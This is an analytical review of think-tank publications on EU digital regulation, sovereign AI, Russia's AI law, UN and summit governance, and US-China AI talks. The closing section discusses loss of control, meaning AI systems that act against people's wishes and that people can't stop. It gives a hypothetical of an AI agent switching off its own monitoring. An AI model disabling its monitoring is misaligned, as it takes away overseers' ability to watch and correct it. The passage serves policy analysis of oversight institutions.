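Some critics, such as Eckles (2021), make nearly the opposite complaint, that heavy regulation protects the largest companies from competition. Scott (2026) agrees, writing in *Navigating the European Union's AI and health data framework* that large international firms can comply with EU digital rules more easily than smaller European ones, and that many have used this advantage to keep their place in the market.

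The Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative published this brief in April. It explains how the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Health Data Space, a law on access to health records, apply together to companies that develop drugs and medical technology. In the past, a company could gather patient records from many countries into one dataset and train a model on it. Under the new system, the records stay in secure facilities in Europe, and the company brings its model to them. This gives patients more protection, but the work is slower and needs more expertise. Scott expects that most companies won't be able to afford separate European and American versions of the same project.

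He advises companies to design for the rules from the start, invest in systems that work with data held in many places, and talk to regulators early. This advice is sensible for a large drug company but does little for the small firms whose disadvantage he describes, and he doesn't recommend anything governments could do to help them.

The brief also overstates how strict the law is. Scott writes that mixing European and other health data will inevitably breach at least one of the three laws, but later says that companies can send such data to the United States under safeguards. He places almost all health and pharmaceutical AI in the high-risk category, although the AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. His timetable is also out of date, because the Omnibus has moved the rules for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

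### The EU-US workshops

The Atlantic Council's *Sovereignty without borders*, which Scott wrote in August 2026 after two workshops, is also about where data is stored and whose law applies to it. The May workshop covered police access to data, and the June one covered digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's control over the technology it depends on. Scott chose the participants, between fourteen and eighteen for each workshop, from among officials, former officials, academics, campaigners and company staff. They met under the Chatham House Rule. Microsoft paid for the paper, and its representatives took part.

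The May workshop looked at the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which lets police in one member state order a company based elsewhere to hand over data directly. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids US providers from giving message content to foreign governments, and the GDPR can block requests in the other direction, so a company may have to break one law to obey another. Under the EU regulation, courts must weigh several factors when this happens, but participants expected that to settle little. They wanted an EU-US agreement, and said talks had been well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025 but had since frozen.

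In June, participants disagreed about what digital sovereignty is for. Some wanted protection against foreign coercion and others wanted a stronger European industry. A third group saw it mainly as a political response to lost trust. Participants said this last motive had come to dominate since early 2026, when Washington demanded control of the Danish territory of Greenland. They faulted the Commission's Technology Sovereignty Package, its June proposals on chips, cloud computing and energy, for pursuing all three aims instead of choosing among them.

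They also disagreed about the danger of a "kill switch", the possibility that Washington could cut Europe off from American cloud services. Some pointed out that countries had lost access to SWIFT, the international bank messaging network, without global finance collapsing. Others thought the dispute over police data already showed how dependence creates legal leverage.

The package would create four levels of assurance for cloud services, from keeping data in Europe up to full European ownership and control. Supporters of strict ownership rules argued that a company headquartered in the United States must obey American legal orders wherever it stores the data, so making it easier to switch providers doesn't remove the problem. Opponents answered that such rules are expensive if applied to ordinary services, and would replace American suppliers with European ones that can't yet operate at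 the same scale.

Scott mostly sides with the opponents. He would reserve European ownership for national security and core state functions, and otherwise rely on common standards and the ability to switch providers. He also wants smaller groups of member states to buy computing power together, and technical talks on police data to continue despite the political deadlock.

Scott's position on ownership would suit Microsoft, which sells cloud services in Europe. He says that no participant or organisation shaped his conclusions, and he sets out the case for ownership fairly. He also says that most participants favoured the narrower approach, but this is weak evidence because he chose them and some worked for the sponsor. He could have reported, without naming anyone, how the company staff and the other participants divided on the question.

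### Who should pay for Europe's "democracy stack"

Scott's other argument about sovereignty concerns the organisations that check whether the rules work. Scott and Woods (2026), in *Europe's Digital Sovereignty Has a Funding Gap*, call them Europe's "democracy stack": independent media, disinformation researchers, groups that monitor compliance, and internet governance bodies. They supply evidence for DSA cases, check facts during elections and go to court over people's rights. If regulators depend too heavily on what companies tell them, as Scott found in 2025, much of the independent evidence would have to come from these organisations.

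The Initiative and the Global Disinformation Index examined the accounts and grants of almost 100 such organisations, whose combined budget was €144 million in 2024. EU institutions provided only 12% of it, while the US government and American foundations provided almost 60%. Funding had grown by 51% since 2021, but almost 40% of the groups lost income between 2023 and 2024. The American share has probably fallen since, because US government money has dried up and many foundations have turned to domestic causes or to AI.

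Scott and Woods want the EU to treat this dependence on American money as it treats dependence on foreign chips and cloud services, and to fund these groups from its next seven-year budget. Replacing all the American money at the 2024 level would cost roughly €600 million over seven years, only about 7% of the €8.6 billion proposed for AgoraEU, the main programme for democratic resilience.

Scott argued in the Atlantic Council's *The case for supporting democratic resilience* (2026) that more money would not be enough. The April paper draws on workshops in several member states and a review of EU spending since 2021. He found that officials valued these groups but the EU funded them through short projects, so more money spent the same way would produce more short projects. He wants long-term funding that lets the groups keep staff and expertise. The Global Disinformation Index (2026), which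 helped to organise the workshops, also judged the proposed budget not yet fit for purpose.

Both organisations have an interest in the answer, since they do the kind of work they want funded, and DFRLab's parent, the Atlantic Council, lost American grants in 2025. The figures are still useful because they come largely from public accounts that anyone can check.

MCC Brussels, a conservative think tank, objects to the whole idea in *A shield against democracy*, arguing that Europe's fact-checkers and disinformation groups already depend on EU money and so are not independent. The 12% average is evidence against this as a general claim, but some groups may still rely almost entirely on EU grants. The objection becomes stronger if Scott and Woods succeed, because a group that relies on the Commission for its income may hesitate to criticise how the Commission enforces the DSA. Long-term grants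 would help, especially if a body outside the Commission awarded them and no single funder supplied most of a group's income.

The EU wants to agree on its next budget by the end of 2026 and pass the necessary laws in 2027. In *EU’s Digital Sovereignty Push Runs Up Against Budget Cuts for Civil Society*, Scott (2026) warned in October that proposed cuts threaten the groups that help enforce the EU's digital rules.

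## Positions on international AI governance

Governments outside Europe also want to depend less on foreign technology, and many now want their own AI. Fellows of the Initiative warned about this in 2024. They based the warning on a broader view, found in most of their international work, that governments should not be the only ones writing the rules for digital technology.

### The sovereignty trap

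"Sovereign AI" means AI models, data and computing power that a state builds or controls itself. The chip designer Nvidia promoted the term in a blog post in February 2024, and by May it was describing sovereign AI to investors as a multibillion-dollar business. Komaitis, Thibaut and three co-authors replied that July in DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap*.

The Initiative accepts that much of the demand for national control over AI is reasonable. Governments fear that the United States could shut down infrastructure they rely on. Poorer countries don't want to supply data for other people's models and then buy the finished product. AI systems also tend to work better for people when developers build and test them where those people live. A state can respond by buying chips, helping to train a national model, collecting text in its own languages, or stopping foreign firms from using its data.

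The paper warns that a democracy that adopts the language of "digital sovereignty" for industrial reasons may lend some respectability to governments that use it to justify censorship. In 2010 the Chinese government declared that the internet in China fell under its sovereign jurisdiction. A year later China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a UN code that made internet policy "the sovereign right of states". European governments usually mean something milder by "digital sovereignty".

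The essay describes three traps. First, states that build AI separately will cooperate less on its risks, and limits on moving data across borders will deprive developers of training material. Second, a state that controls the AI may become the only judge of its citizens' rights. It might increase surveillance to gather data, and officials who assemble a national dataset tend to have a narrower idea of the nation than civil society groups do, so minorities lose out. Third, a government can turn the system against its opponents. A model trained mostly on official sources may treat a protest or a newspaper as a security threat, and China already censors its domestic models' output.

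The argument is convincing for governments that already censor, but much weaker as a general case, because nearly all the evidence comes from China and the paper concentrates on control over data. A country can buy chips or collect recordings of a neglected language without blocking any data at its borders. The paper mentions these gentler policies in a footnote but doesn't explain which of the traps would apply to them.

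The case for sovereign AI has also become stronger since 2024. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes how the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. The incident showed that the model might be dangerous, but people abroad were mainly alarmed that Washington had a "kill switch", a power that participants in Scott's workshop on Europe had argued about. British firms raised less dramatic concerns about trade disputes, access to cloud services and the prices that big American providers set, according to a government study quoted in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* (2025).

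An international forum is no help to a hospital system that loses its AI supplier overnight. A government might therefore sensibly pay for a domestic model that is worse than the best American one, much as countries keep grain reserves when imports are cheaper. Even some American officials see the appeal. In *Sovereign remedies* (2025), Trisha Ray, who co-wrote the 2024 essay, quotes Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to Trump, as saying that every country wants some control over its destiny on AI.

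It is less clear that sovereign AI provides this insurance. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found that most products from the smaller companies in this market are built on foreign technology, and that the big providers' versions often change the form of a customer's dependence without ending it. Brookings (2026) similarly concluded that no country can separate itself entirely from the global supply of research, chips and data. These findings support the doubts Komaitis and his colleagues raised in their 2024 essay about the promise of sovereign AI, but not their fear that states would isolate themselves. So far, the market has mostly offered states a wider mix of suppliers.

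### Russia's offer to other governments

Eto Buziashvili, who leads DFRLab's research on Russian information operations, examined Russia as an AI seller that closely fits the 2024 warning. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* discusses Russia's first federal AI law, which President Putin signed in July 2026 and which took effect on 1 September.

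The law covers models with at least a billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. It creates a "sovereign" category, for models that a Russian developer controls throughout and can fully reproduce, and a "national" category, which allows foreign components under open licences. Models in both categories must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a government check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

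The law does not list forbidden questions. Developers who want the official label have to satisfy the state beforehand, so Buziashvili expects them to block more than the law requires, out of caution. She cites a 2025 study which found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT often refuse to answer.

Russia is also poorly placed to promote independence in AI. Its imports of AI-related chips in 2024 were 84% below their level before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, excluding some shipments through third countries. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russian AI development, said in May 2026 that it was looking for Chinese chips. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models handled only 54% of the text processed on its cloud platform for businesses in the first half of 2026, while the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek handled about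 35%.

Sberbank is nevertheless courting governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that can't afford to build AI themselves. One of its executives admitted the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign models, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt. Buziashvili asks whether such a customer would own a copy it could run and modify at home, or only have access to a service in Russia. The law doesn't settle who would control the updates, the content filters and the customer's data, or who could suspend the service. The customer may also want the filters for itself, to suppress opposition material or flag citizens who ask sensitive questions.

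Buziashvili's Atlantic Council article warns about a Russian offer but identifies no government that has bought a system on these terms. Her questions are still useful, and a careful government would ask American and Chinese suppliers the same ones, since a Kenyan ministry that rents a model from a California company also needs to know who can turn it off.

### Who gets to write the rules

The Initiative prefers multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society groups and technical experts help make rules alongside governments. Under multilateral governance, states negotiate with one another and everyone else can at most offer advice. Komaitis (2024), in *A brave new reality after the UN’s Global Digital Compact*, traces the multistakeholder approach to the way the internet grew. No single government or company controlled the early network, and it could expand only if engineers,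 standards bodies, businesses and states cooperated. The term "multistakeholder" caught on after the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process of the early 2000s.

Komaitis thinks the UN retreated from this model in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. Outsiders had two minutes each at consultations, and the chairs ended one session while people were still waiting to speak. Komaitis did welcome the compact's sections on human rights and internet access.

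He was also unhappy about moving coordination to an office under the Secretary-General in New York. UN bodies in Geneva generally accept statements from civil society, but in New York a group needs a member state as a partner even to hold an event. Komaitis also noticed that the 2003 summit declaration was written in the name of "the representatives of the peoples of the world", whereas the Compact is written in the name of governments.

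He names China as one of the few winners. China worked closely with the G-77, a coalition of 134 developing countries, and they mostly took a common position on the Compact, which they did not do in the parallel talks on space and climate. He grants that China did not get its state-led model into the text, but thinks it gained a platform and allies for later negotiations.

His evidence supports the complaint about exclusion better than the claim about China. Russia tried to derail the agreement at the last minute. According to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, Russia and Argentina both formally dissociated themselves from it. Russia would have had little reason to do this if the text had served authoritarian governments well.

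There is also a respectable case for letting governments lead. They can pass laws and fine companies, and many of them answer to voters, which companies and campaign groups do not. A small developing country has the same vote as the United States in the UN General Assembly. At an open technical meeting, influence goes to whoever can afford to send experts, often American companies and Western organisations. The G-77 countries may prefer the UN for this reason, without any prompting from China. Komaitis's essay on the Compact barely considers this possibility, although "The sovereignty trap" took the same countries' wish for autonomy seriously.

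The internet may also be a poor model for AI. Network operators had to agree on technical standards because a network that can't connect to the others is nearly worthless. AI developers don't need each other in this way, and a company may gain an advantage by ignoring a shared safety standard. Voluntary cooperation will probably be harder to sustain in AI than it was among network operators.

### The Paris summit

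Komaitis applied the same test to the AI Action Summit, which France hosted with India in February 2025. In DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), he reports that the hosts had promised inclusion, but civil society groups struggled to get tickets. On the second day, governments met behind closed doors and wrote the final statement alone. The United States and Britain then declined to sign it. Komaitis compares such summits to the Olympic Games, which rarely repay their cost but make the host look good, and concludes that they are not designed to have a real impact.

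That goes too far, because Britain and the United States both announced their AI safety institutes around the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Komaitis himself later made such institutes central to his proposals.

Komaitis's complaint about access has held up better. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (March 2026) covers the summits up to New Delhi and finds that governments gradually let more people in without giving them much say over agendas or outcomes. It compares the summits to trade shows. Komaitis sits on the organisation's board, so this support is not quite independent.

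Writing about the same summit in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Scott argues that policymakers' attention had moved from safety, including fears that AI might eventually destroy humanity, to economic growth. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that America led in AI and intended to keep its lead. President Macron said Europe would simplify its rules, and the European Commission's president announced €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure, with companies promising another €150 billion.

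The mood Scott described in Paris did not last. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) treats the order as a sharp change of direction. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considers the order's framework sensible but objects that the order does not make it mandatory.

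### Marking up a security policy

The Initiative's most detailed work on US policy is a "markup" of the National Security Memorandum on AI, which President Biden issued in October 2024 to govern how the military and intelligence agencies adopt the technology. In a markup, the Initiative invites experts to comment on particular passages of a policy and adds a summary. The Council's technology programmes had already marked up a State Department strategy in May 2024, with Jackson among the commenters.

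DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appeared three days before Biden left office. Its ten contributors included Komaitis and Ray. They liked the requirement for unclassified reports and the role of privacy and civil liberties officials. Their criticisms show what the Initiative looks for in a policy:

- The memorandum defines terms such as "national security systems" so broadly that agencies could apply the rules inconsistently.
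- Some of its bans on particular uses of AI are so narrow that harmful uses may fall outside them.
- Its provisions for training may not protect staff against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's answer over one's own judgement, or prevent deliberate misuse.

Jackson made the same objection to loose definitions in foreign speech laws in 2021. It matters more here because most people whom an intelligence agency wrongly flags will never find out and so can't complain. Narrow bans and clear terms therefore have to provide some of the protection that appeals provide elsewhere.

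In June 2026 Trump replaced the memorandum that the commentary discussed with one that, according to the consultancy ML Strategies, directs agencies to speed up their use of AI in intelligence and warfare. The contributors chose to comment on principles rather than on the use of a memorandum, so most of their points could also apply to the new one. Their point about automation bias seems more urgent if officers are to adopt these systems faster.

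### Institutions for trust and safety

By July 2026, Komaitis had shifted his focus from who should take part in AI governance to what they should build. He wrote the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva. He argues that governments and international bodies keep publishing principles, but nobody is responsible for making them work.

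He proposes linking the existing institutes for AI safety and security into a federated network, which could start work without a treaty. The institutes would stay independent but share methods, tests and data, report incidents in a common format, and keep an up-to-date record of which countries can carry out which tasks. He would organise much of this by region, through bodies such as the Smart Africa AI Council, because tests from a handful of rich countries may miss how a model behaves in other languages and societies.

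The common format for incidents is the best part of the proposal, and agreeing on its headings would take little effort. If a medical chatbot gives the same dangerous advice in Nairobi and Lyon, and two institutes record it under different headings, neither will learn that the fault is in the model.

The rest depends on money and powers that Komaitis doesn't discuss. An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it or a law requires it, and the US order of June 2026 relies on the developer's consent. A regional institute in Africa would have even less bargaining power. The network might also split along political lines. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

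Scott would start with a smaller group. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), a paper for the Council's commission on AI, calls for coalitions, compatible standards and shared public institutions among the United States, its allies and partner countries, partly to promote democratic values. Such a group would find it easier to agree, but it would leave out many of the countries Komaitis complains are absent.

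### Trump, Xi and the loss of control

In September 2026, fears of a catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Thibaut's view is clear from the title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), which continues "Don't count them out either". Campbell (2026) similarly judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, written for *Time*, that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. Roughly that narrower cooperation followed, as Axios reported that month that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents.

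The talks are awkward for the Initiative's view of governance. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted before the meeting that OpenAI's chief scientist had written in favour of coordinating to slow development, but the company had not formally paused development. It argued that key groups may not engage with the idea until Washington or Beijing treats it as at least possible. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* adds that no responsible country wants to unleash such a risk, though rivalry has kept past efforts disjointed. A slowdown would require inspecting data centres and punishing cheating, which only states can do.

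Outside engineers would still have to design the inspections, and civil liberties groups could check that two governments inclined towards surveillance were not using a safety agreement to expand it. The Initiative is better equipped to work on the surveillance problem than most organisations that write about catastrophic risk.

The initiative has so far written very little about loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against people's wishes and that people can't stop. DFRLab's *Digital Policy* publication list has twelve entries from February 2025 to September 2026, on subjects such as European funding, Chinese infrastructure and a Russian messaging app. Judging by their titles and summaries, none is about loss of control. The markup came closest when its contributors warned against depending too heavily on AI, but they were concerned about officials deferring to AI, which is a different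 problem from AI resisting human control. In 2025, Scott mentioned the fear of human extinction only as something politicians had stopped discussing.

The subject became harder to avoid in 2026, and Thibaut's article treated it as a question of diplomacy. The Initiative's priorities seem to have changed less. In July, Komaitis listed existential risk among the debates that take up "considerable time" while institutions go unbuilt. A small rights group can reasonably leave the technical work to others, particularly when censorship and surveillance are already hurting people. But his network of institutes would have to decide what to test for and which incidents to record. Its common format would need a category for an AI agent that switched off its own monitoring, even if the agent had violated nobody's rights.
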